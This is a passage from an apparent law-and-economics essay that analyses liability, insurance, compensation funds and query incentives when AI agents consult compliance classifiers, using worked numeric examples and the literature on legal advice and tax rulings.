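With a gain of $100 and harm of $5,000, the threshold is 1.96%. If the provider earns $6 for each permit and pays for all the harm, it profits from a permit only when $5,000 times the risk is less than $6, so it will block any act with a risk above 0.12%.

An act with a 1% chance of being forbidden has an expected gain of $99 and an expected harm of $50, so it is worth $49 to society on average. The provider earns only $6 from permitting the act and expects to pay $50 for the harm, so the provider answers "forbidden".

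Over a year, the effect can be large. Suppose 900,000 of the permits in the example are for routine acts, and 180 of those (0.02%) are wrong. The other 87,140 are for riskier acts, and 920 of those (about 1.06%) are wrong.

| | Provider permits both kinds | Provider blocks the riskier kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | $5.92 million | $5.40 million |
| Harm, which the provider pays for | $5.50 million | $0.90 million |
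| Provider's surplus | $0.42 million | $4.50 million |
| Operators' gains from lawful acts | $98.60 million | $89.98 million |
| Operators' gains minus harm | $93.10 million | $89.08 million |

The provider makes about $4.1 million more by blocking the riskier acts, while society loses about $4 million. Some operators would look for a more permissive provider, but competitors with the same liability would have the same incentive to block them. Charging for every query instead of every permit would make the problem worse, because each permit would then add to the provider's costs but not to its income.

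Making the provider pay only part of the harm helps, but it also weakens the provider's incentive to improve the classifier. If the provider paid 6%, it would permit acts with a risk of up to 2%, which is about right. But suppose it could spend $200,000 on improvements that would prevent 220 wrong permits and $1.1 million of harm a year. At a 6% share, it would save only $66,000 a year, so it wouldn't make the improvements. It would have to pay about 18% of the harm for the improvements to recover their cost within a year, but it would then block acts with a risk above roughly 0.7%.

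A price that varies with risk largely avoids this trade-off. The provider could pay for all the harm and charge $7 for a permit with a 0.02% risk and $56 for one with a 1% risk. Operators would still buy the $56 permit, because the act is worth $100 to them. The provider would in effect be selling insurance along with its answer, so it would have to estimate r fairly well for each class of acts.

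### Sanction relief and provider indemnity

The simplest mixed rule cancels the operator's sanctions but still requires it to compensate its victims. Operators as a group would pay the $5.5 million. An operator considering an act with a 5% chance of being forbidden would expect to pay $250 for a gain of $100, so it would have good reason to hold back despite the classifier's "permitted" answer.

Making the operator pay gives the classifier's provider only an indirect reason to improve it. Operators may switch to a more accurate classifier, but only if they can compare error rates for the acts they care about. Victims also go unpaid if they can't trace the operator or if it is bankrupt.

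An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's loss, could give the provider a more direct incentive to avoid wrongly permitting harm. The retailer would pay its customers $100,000, and the provider would reimburse $80,000. Leaving the retailer with $20,000 of the loss would give it a reason to question a surprising answer. The indemnity shouldn't apply if the agent misdescribed the campaign, because the provider couldn't have prevented that mistake. The provider should also charge more when the risk is higher, or it will block campaigns it should permit.

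Victims' compensation shouldn't depend on whether the classifier's provider can pay. If a shared classifier gave 1,000 retailers the same wrong answer, the retailers would owe their customers $100 million in total. A provider that earned $6 million a year couldn't reimburse them all. If the retailers remain liable to their customers and the provider goes bankrupt, the retailers bear the loss before their customers do.

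### Funds and insurance

A compensation fund could pay victims without waiting for a lawsuit. In the example, a $5.50 fee on each query would raise the whole $5.5 million, before administrative costs. Under the European directive, member states may use compensation schemes when the liable companies are insolvent or nobody is liable under its rules. These schemes should preferably be "not funded by public revenue", and query fees would satisfy that.

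A flat fee makes cautious operators subsidize risky ones. A permit for a routine act creates about $1 of expected harm and a permit for a riskier act about $53, yet both operators pay the same. The fund also doesn't, by itself, give anyone a reason to prevent mistakes. It would need to charge more for riskier acts and for less accurate classifiers, and recover its payments from operators that lied.

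Shared errors are a problem for a fund too. If 1,000 retailers ask one classifier about the same forbidden campaign, the average loss is $11 million, but the actual loss is either nothing or $100 million. A fund that collected $11 million a year for such campaigns would take about nine years to save $100 million, and the wrong answer might come in the first year. The fund would need permission to borrow or backing from a larger insurer.

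Private insurers face the same risk and may respond by limiting what they pay for any one error. Their advantage over a flat-fee fund is that they can base premiums on the operator's record, the classifier it uses and the kinds of acts its agents carry out. They can also require operators to keep logs and pay the first part of any claim. Many jurisdictions restrict insurance against fines, so a safe harbor that cancels sanctions would remove the part of the loss that is hardest for operators to insure.

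Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for people who deploy agents could impede the use of agents if deployers have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. They use this to argue for the legal infrastructure they propose, but don't estimate the size of the effect. The concern is reasonable for serious or widely shared errors, but less convincing for ordinary ones, which cost an average of $5.57 per permit in the example.

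| Rule | Who has a reason to prevent errors | When victims may go unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction relief only | Mainly the operator | The operator is bankrupt or untraceable |
| Sanction relief plus provider indemnity | The operator and the provider | The operator is bankrupt or untraceable |
| Fund with a flat fee | Nobody, unless the fund can recover its payments | One shared error empties the fund |
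| Compulsory insurance with risk-based premiums | The operator, and the provider if premiums reflect its accuracy | Claims exceed the insurer's limit |

Since no single rule passes both tests in every case, a legislature could combine several. The retailer would owe no penalty, but it would owe its customers $100,000 and have to carry insurance for such claims. It might pay the first $10,000 itself. Its insurer would pay the other $90,000 and recover part of that from the provider, because the classifier had misapplied the rule on consent. If the retailer's agent had concealed opt-outs that would have changed the classifier's answer, the provider would owe nothing for those messages. A small fund would pay the customers only if neither the retailer nor its insurer could.

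## How protection changes the incentive to ask

Rules about penalties, compensation and insurance for wrong "permitted" answers matter only if operators let their agents consult a classifier. A safe harbor can give more operators a reason to do so, but it also changes which classifier they prefer.

### What a query is worth

Suppose an act would earn the agent's operator 100 (b) and has a 10% chance of being forbidden (p). As in the example about truthful descriptions, regulators catch half of all forbidden acts (q) and the sanction is 2,000 (s). Suppose for now that victims never claim compensation. If the agent acts without asking, the operator gains 100 and expects to pay 10% of 50% of 2,000, which is also 100. Acting without asking is therefore worth 0 on average, the same as doing nothing.

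Now suppose the agent can consult a classifier for free. As before, the classifier permits 11% of forbidden acts (m) and blocks 0.4% of lawful ones (f). Out of 1,000 such acts, it permits 11 of the 100 forbidden ones and about 896 of the 900 lawful ones. An agent that acts only with a permit earns its operator 100 per act, or an average of 90.7 per query. Without protection, the operator expects to pay 1,000 for each of the 11 wrong permits, or 11 per query, which leaves 79.7. If a safe harbor cancels the sanctions, the operator keeps all 90.7.

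In general, asking without protection is worth

(1 − p)(1 − f)b + pm(b − qs)

and protection adds pmqs, which is 11 here. Most of the value comes from the information, because the classifier stops the agent from carrying out 89 of the 100 forbidden acts. This weakens the argument that operators won't ask unless a "permitted" answer protects them. In this example they have a good reason to ask anyway.

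The result is different if the classifier permits half of all forbidden acts.

| | Classifier permits 11% of forbidden acts | Classifier permits 50% of forbidden acts |
|---|---|---|
| Value of asking without protection | 79.7 | 44.6 |
| Value of asking with protection | 90.7 | 94.6 |
| Amount that protection adds | 11 | 50 |

An unprotected operator loses 35.1 per query by switching to the lenient classifier, while a protected one gains 3.9. In the extreme case, a classifier that permits everything is worth nothing to an unprotected operator but 100 to a protected one, more than any honest classifier could be worth.

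This preference harms other people. The lenient classifier lets through 50 forbidden acts in every 1,000 queries instead of 11. If each act causes $5,000 of harm, as in the earlier example of a year's wrong permits, switching to the lenient classifier earns the operator $3.90 per query and costs the victims $195 per query.

A safe harbor therefore needs to set a limit on miss rates and protect operators only if they relied on a classifier that meets it. Protected operators will tend to choose the most lenient classifier that qualifies, and providers competing for their business may let their miss rates rise towards the limit. A legislature should set the limit at a miss rate it would accept from every provider, rather than at a looser one that it expects most of them to beat.

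### Other ways to make operators prefer accuracy

The protected operator only weakly prefers leniency, because a wrong permit earns it just 100. If the safe harbor cut the sanction from 2,000 to just over 200, the operator would expect to lose slightly more than 100 in sanctions on each wrong permit and would again prefer the accurate classifier.

Compensation can have the same effect. The retailer owed each customer $10, more than the about $6 it made from each message. But if fewer than 60% of customers claim, illegal messages become profitable again. Many people would not bother to claim $10, so an accuracy standard is useful even when the safe harbor leaves victims' claims in place.

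A regulator could also spare honest operators without promising to do so. *Knowledge About Legal Sanctions* (Bundy and Elhauge, 1993) discusses legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's observation that the law can announce a harsh rule to the public while courts apply a milder one. The rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse partly works this way, because courts make exceptions to it. Operators that expected to face the full sanction for acting on a wrong "permitted" answer would choose accurate classifiers, and the regulator could then quietly waive the sanction.

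This would probably not work for long with AI agents, which can search enforcement records and would soon discover how often the regulator waives sanctions. It would also be unfair to operators that gave up lawful business because they believed the threat.

### Which operators ask

In the economic model in Shavell's *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts* (1988), people get legal advice before acting if it is worth more than it costs. Its value depends on how likely it is to change their decision and how much they would gain from the act. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) describes who will therefore seek information about the law. People with little to gain may give up the activity, and people with a lot to gain may go ahead and accept the risk. Those in between are the most likely to find out what the law requires.

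The query example shows the same pattern if only the operator's gain changes. The table gives the value of asking the 11% classifier, compared with the best the operator could do without it.

| Gain from the act | Best choice without asking | Value of asking, unprotected | Value of asking, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Hold back | 7.1 | 18.1 |
| 100 | Either | 79.7 | 90.7 |
| 500 | Act | 42.7 | 53.7 |
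| 900 | Act | 5.7 | 16.7 |

The operator with a gain of 100 values the information most because, without it, the operator could not decide whether to act. The original example is therefore the one in which an unprotected operator has the most reason to ask.

Protection adds 11 to the value of asking in every row, but it matters more to the operators with gains of 20 and 900. If a query cost 10, those two would ask only if a "permitted" answer protected them. If queries are free, all four operators ask with or without protection, which affects only their choice of classifier. The cheaper it is to ask, the less a safe harbor can encourage asking, and classifiers are likely to be much cheaper than lawyers.

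Kaplow also notes that deterrence gives no general reason to punish people less for breaking the law by mistake. Lower sanctions may make sense when the punishment is costly to society, as imprisonment is. A fine mostly moves money from the operator to the government, so the case for canceling it has to rest more on fairness than on deterrence.

### When asking helps other people

An answer that is useful to the operator isn't always good for society. According to Bundy and Elhauge, Shavell concluded that definitive advice about whether an act is punishable can only improve behavior, because it either stops people from doing something forbidden or frees them to do something lawful. Advice about the size of the sanction and the chance of getting caught also improves behavior if the expected sanction equals the harm. If the expected sanction is too low, the same advice may encourage harmful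 acts. Advice that helps people reduce their sanctions is undesirable in his model, because it can only lead to more harmful acts.

Without protection, a "permitted" answer is mostly advice, and not definitive advice, about whether an act is punishable. A classifier that added "regulators catch 1% of these" would also be giving advice about the chance of being caught, which is of more doubtful value to society. If the sanction were 2,000, the expected penalty would be only 20, so an operator that knew this would go ahead for a gain of 100 even if the act caused 5,000 of harm.

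Under a safe harbor, a "permitted" answer both informs the operator and lowers the sanction. With the accurate classifier, the information is worth 79.7 and the lower sanction 11, but with the lenient one, the lower sanction is worth more. The accuracy standard keeps protected advice closer to the kind that Shavell considered beneficial.

Bundy and Elhauge object that Shavell's conclusions assume an unrealistically precise legal system. In one of their examples, courts correctly judge whether a driver involved in an accident was negligent 80% of the time, and the penalty is $5,000. A negligent driver then expects to pay $4,000 and a careful one $1,000. Raising the penalty would further deter both negligent and careful driving. Legislators can at best choose a good compromise, so accurate advice will sometimes discourage a useful act or encourage a harmful one.

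This is a fair criticism, and it applies to the retailer. A rule requiring consent to advertising will forbid some offers that customers would have welcomed, and a correct "forbidden" answer stops those too. But Bundy and Elhauge conclude that advice tends to improve behavior overall if legislators have set the sanctions well, unless people's ignorance of the law is skewed in a particular direction. If legislators chose the best compromise for people who know the sanctions, mistaken beliefs about them will usually make behavior worse.

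### When people ask too much

Even helpful advice can cost more than it is worth to society. In *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, Kaplow and Shavell (1992) found that whether people seek too much legal advice depends on the liability rule and on what the advice reveals.

Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Kaplow and Shavell found that people then seek the right amount of advice about properly determined liability. Kaplow explains that they do so because they bear all the costs of their activity, including that of the information.

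Kaplow and Shavell found that people seek too much advice under a negligence rule, which makes them pay damages only if they took less care than the law requires. In a made-up example of how this can happen, an operator can run a safety check that costs 10. The law requires the check for half of the operator's acts, where it cuts expected harm from 40 to 20, but not for the other half, where it cuts expected harm only from 12 to 8. The operator can't tell which acts require the check, but an adviser can.

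| | Without advice | With advice | Gain from advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of checks | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Average harm to others | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| Total cost to society | 24 | 21 | 3 |

Without advice, the operator checks every act, because skipping the required checks would make it liable. With advice, it checks only half of them. Under strict liability, it would pay for the checks and the harm, so the advice would be worth 3 to it, the same as its value to society. Under negligence, it doesn't pay for the extra harm caused by skipping checks, so the advice is worth 5 to it. It would buy the advice for 4, even though this would leave society worse off by 1.

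Asking the classifier more often than necessary matters little when each answer costs a fraction of a cent, but the cost could be significant if a lawyer had to review every doubtful answer.

Kaplow and Shavell found that, under both rules, people seek too much advice when the advice identifies errors the legal system is expected to make. If an adviser discovers that courts will overlook a missing check of the useful kind, the operator saves 10 by skipping the check, and other people suffer an extra 20 of harm. The operator would pay for that advice even though it makes society worse off.

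A safe harbor turns a classifier's wrong permits into errors of this sort, because it removes a sanction that the operator should have faced. In an earlier example, a classifier missed 5% of all forbidden acts but 62% of illegal advertising campaigns. A protected operator that knew this could expect to gain 62 from submitting an illegal campaign worth 100, without having to misdescribe it. Operators would pay consultants to find such weak spots, or have their agents search for them.

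An unprotected operator that learned the classifier often missed illegal advertising would have more reason to consult a lawyer before sending an advertisement. Publishing error rates for each class of acts therefore makes unprotected operators more careful, but it also shows protected operators which illegal acts the classifier is likely to permit. Providers should still publish the rates, but protection should end automatically in any class where the miss rate exceeds the limit. An operator that knew about a weakness before the provider did and deliberately exploited it should not be able to claim that it relied on the answer in good faith.

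### Why taxpayers rarely ask for rulings

Under these models, people should ask when the answer is useful and cheap, but taxpayers seem to ask much less often than that. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, counted 5,782 letter rulings that the IRS issued to individual taxpayers in 1981, but only 1,436 in 2007. In 2007, taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the IRS.

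Fees and delays partly explain why few taxpayers ask for rulings. The standard fee had reached $10,000 by 2007, and a formal ruling often took three to six months. But rulings were already uncommon before the IRS introduced a fee in 1987, and taxpayers can often learn within 21 days which way the IRS is leaning. Givati argues that the main reasons taxpayers don't ask are strategic, and gives five such reasons.

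Asking the IRS for a ruling draws its attention to a transaction. The IRS audited about 1% of individual tax returns in 2007, but it examines every transaction that a taxpayer asks about. It audits some large companies every year, but even then its auditors may overlook a doubtful item that a ruling request would reveal.

A ruling also comes from the IRS's national office, whose staff have more expertise than the local auditors. But taxpayers do better with an official who makes more mistakes, because they can appeal a mistake that costs them money and keep quiet about one that saves them money. This is much like a protected operator's preference for a lenient classifier.

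The IRS may be less generous in a ruling than in an audit because it publishes its rulings. The rulings don't formally bind other cases, but taxpayers and courts cite them, so a ruling that favors one taxpayer can reduce what the IRS collects from many others.

The last reason is that a taxpayer who has already acted may be in a stronger bargaining position. In Givati's example, a transaction earns $100,000 before tax. The tax will be either $20,000 or $80,000, with an 80% chance that a court would choose the higher tax. The taxpayer could instead make $40,000 from a different transaction. If the taxpayer asks first and gets an unfavorable ruling, going ahead and appealing would be worth $32,000 on average, so the taxpayer takes the $40,000. But a taxpayer who has already completed the transaction can no longer switch, and will appeal because $32,000 is better than the $20,000 left after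 paying the higher tax. If the IRS fears that losing the case would set a costly precedent, it may accept the lower tax to avoid going to court.

Givati sees two reasons to ask but thinks they are usually weaker than the reasons not to. A taxpayer who asks can sometimes get a favorable ruling by threatening to switch to a transaction that produces less tax. Asking also avoids penalties, but taxpayers rarely face them when the law is ambiguous and their interpretation is reasonable. Taxpayers seem to ask when a mistake would be disastrous. In 2007 the IRS issued 123 rulings on corporate spin-offs and transactions by private foundations, where an error can create large tax bills for shareholders or make managers personally liable.

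The comparison with court cases and appeals is rough, because many of those disputes are partly about facts that a ruling could not have settled. Givati infers taxpayers' motives from their incentives and does not test them directly. But the explanation also fits the Justice Department's rarely used opinions on foreign bribery.

### Fees, and why authorities offer rulings

Another explanation, from Diller, Kortebusch and colleagues (2015) in *Boon or Bane?*, is that a ruling is worthless to an investor who would go ahead whatever it said. To use a scaled-up version of their illustrative numbers, suppose there is a 40% chance that the tax authority will charge an investor an extra $10,000. If the project would otherwise earn $4,000, the investor would make nothing on average without a ruling. With one, the investor goes ahead only if the answer is favorable and makes $2,400 on average, so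 the ruling is worth up to $2,400. If the project would otherwise earn $12,000, the investor goes ahead even after an unfavorable answer and would pay nothing for a ruling. At a fee of $2,000, asking is worthwhile only for projects that would otherwise earn between about $3,300 and $5,000.

In their basic model, a tax authority that wants to maximize revenue sets the fee for a ruling so high that no investor strictly prefers to ask. Rulings lead to as many investments as they prevent, but the prevented investments are more profitable and would have yielded more tax. The authority gains from charging a lower fee only if rulings substantially reduce its audit costs or help it detect doubtful tax positions.

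The first result applies poorly to a regulator that wants to prevent harm. A tax authority loses revenue when a ruling stops a profitable investment, but a consumer regulator succeeds when its classifier stops an illegal campaign. The consumer regulator therefore has good reason to make queries free.

The result about detection is more worrying. A regulator might offer a classifier partly because the queries reveal what operators are planning, and operators might avoid using the classifier for that reason.

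Diller and colleagues also mention Luxembourg, where rulings were very popular. In 2014 journalists published secret agreements in which the country's authorities had approved the tax arrangements of more than 350 companies. Diller and colleagues attribute the demand to the great uncertainty around these arrangements, which would have been worth little without favorable tax treatment. The companies probably also asked because they expected a "yes". Together with Givati's figures, this suggests that businesses may avoid a strict authority and seek out an accommodating one, much as protected operators would with classifiers.

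### When enforcers can read the logs

An agent can consult a classifier in seconds, so fees and delays will rarely discourage it. The attention that a query attracts could still be a serious deterrent. A regulator can easily search a million queries with software, and it may be able to demand a private provider's logs too.

Suppose an act would earn its operator 200, with the other numbers as before. Acting without asking is worth 100, and asking is worth 170.5 without protection. But the operator has already done similar acts, which are illegal if the new one is. If the classifier answers "forbidden", the regulator sees the log and investigates, which raises the chance of a sanction for each past act from 50% to 90%. There is an 8.9% chance that the act is illegal and the classifier answers "forbidden", so asking adds 71.2 to the expected sanction for each past act.

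| Similar acts in the past | Acting without asking | Asking, unprotected | Asking, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 170.5 | 181.5 |
| One | 100 | 99.3 | 110.3 |
| Two | 100 | 28.1 | 39.1 |

One past act is just enough to deter an unprotected operator from asking the classifier, and a protected operator is deterred after two. Protection against wrong "permitted" answers doesn't help much here because the operator fears a correct "forbidden" answer. The operators with the most to hide are also the ones whose future acts a classifier could most usefully stop.

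A better remedy is to bar enforcers from using a query about a new act to investigate older ones. In the example, this restores the value of asking to 170.5, however many similar acts the operator has carried out. Some past violations would go unpunished, but the regulator would probably not have learned about them from an operator that never asked. The regulator should still be able to investigate if it finds other evidence, such as a customer's complaint.

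### A "forbidden" answer as proof of knowledge

The log can also hurt an operator that goes ahead after the classifier answers "forbidden". If a statute triples the sanction for willful violations, a prosecutor could use the answer to show that the operator knew the act was illegal.

A higher sanction for acting after a "forbidden" answer matters only to an operator that would otherwise ignore that answer. Suppose an act would earn its operator 1,500. Even if the act were certainly forbidden, the expected sanction would be only 1,000, so the operator would act despite a "forbidden" answer. But if that answer tripled the sanction, the operator would expect to pay nearly 3,000 and would not act. The operator therefore does better by not asking, because acting without a query is worth 1,400, while asking is worth only 1,350, or 1,361 with protection.

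Keeping "forbidden" answers out of court could encourage this operator to ask, but the extra query would prevent no harm because the operator would ignore the answer. A general ban on using the logs in court would mostly benefit operators that want to know their risk but don't intend to reduce it. The IRS's approach to withdrawn ruling requests is a better model because it shields only taxpayers who abandon the transaction.

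A "forbidden" answer is stronger evidence when the classifier rarely blocks lawful acts. If 10% of queried acts are unlawful and the classifier blocks 0.4% of lawful ones, about 96% of its "forbidden" answers are correct. If it blocks 20% of lawful acts, only about a third are. An operator that ignored a classifier with the higher error rate might reasonably have thought it was wrong, especially if a lawyer had reviewed and approved the plan. Courts should therefore treat a "forbidden" answer as evidence that the operator knew the act was unlawful, but not as conclusive proof. Otherwise, operators with lawful plans would avoid consulting a cautious classifier.

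### Penalties for not asking

A legislature could encourage asking without making it safer, for example by increasing the sanction for a forbidden act if the agent never consulted a classifier. In the example with a gain of 200, the unprotected operator with two similar past acts would start asking if the extra sanction were at least about 1,440, on top of the usual 2,000. Barring enforcers from using the query against the past acts would also lead this operator to ask, without raising anyone's sanction.

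A penalty for not asking also works only if regulators catch enough violations and the excuses are narrow. Givati points out that a taxpayer can often avoid a negligence penalty by showing a reasonable basis for a position, even if the position's chance of success was well below 50%. If operators could avoid the penalty for not asking as easily, it would have little effect. But if no excuses were allowed, it would punish an operator whose agent had no reason to suspect that a rule applied.

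Operators might also make token queries to whichever classifier is most likely to answer "permitted", so a query should avoid the penalty for not asking only if the classifier meets the safe harbor's accuracy standard. The penalty would be easiest to justify where an agent can ask in seconds and the act is often illegal and affects many people, such as advertising to thousands of phone numbers. An operator whose agent didn't ask but acted lawfully should pay nothing, since nobody was harmed and a query would have made no difference, except occasionally to block the act by mistake.
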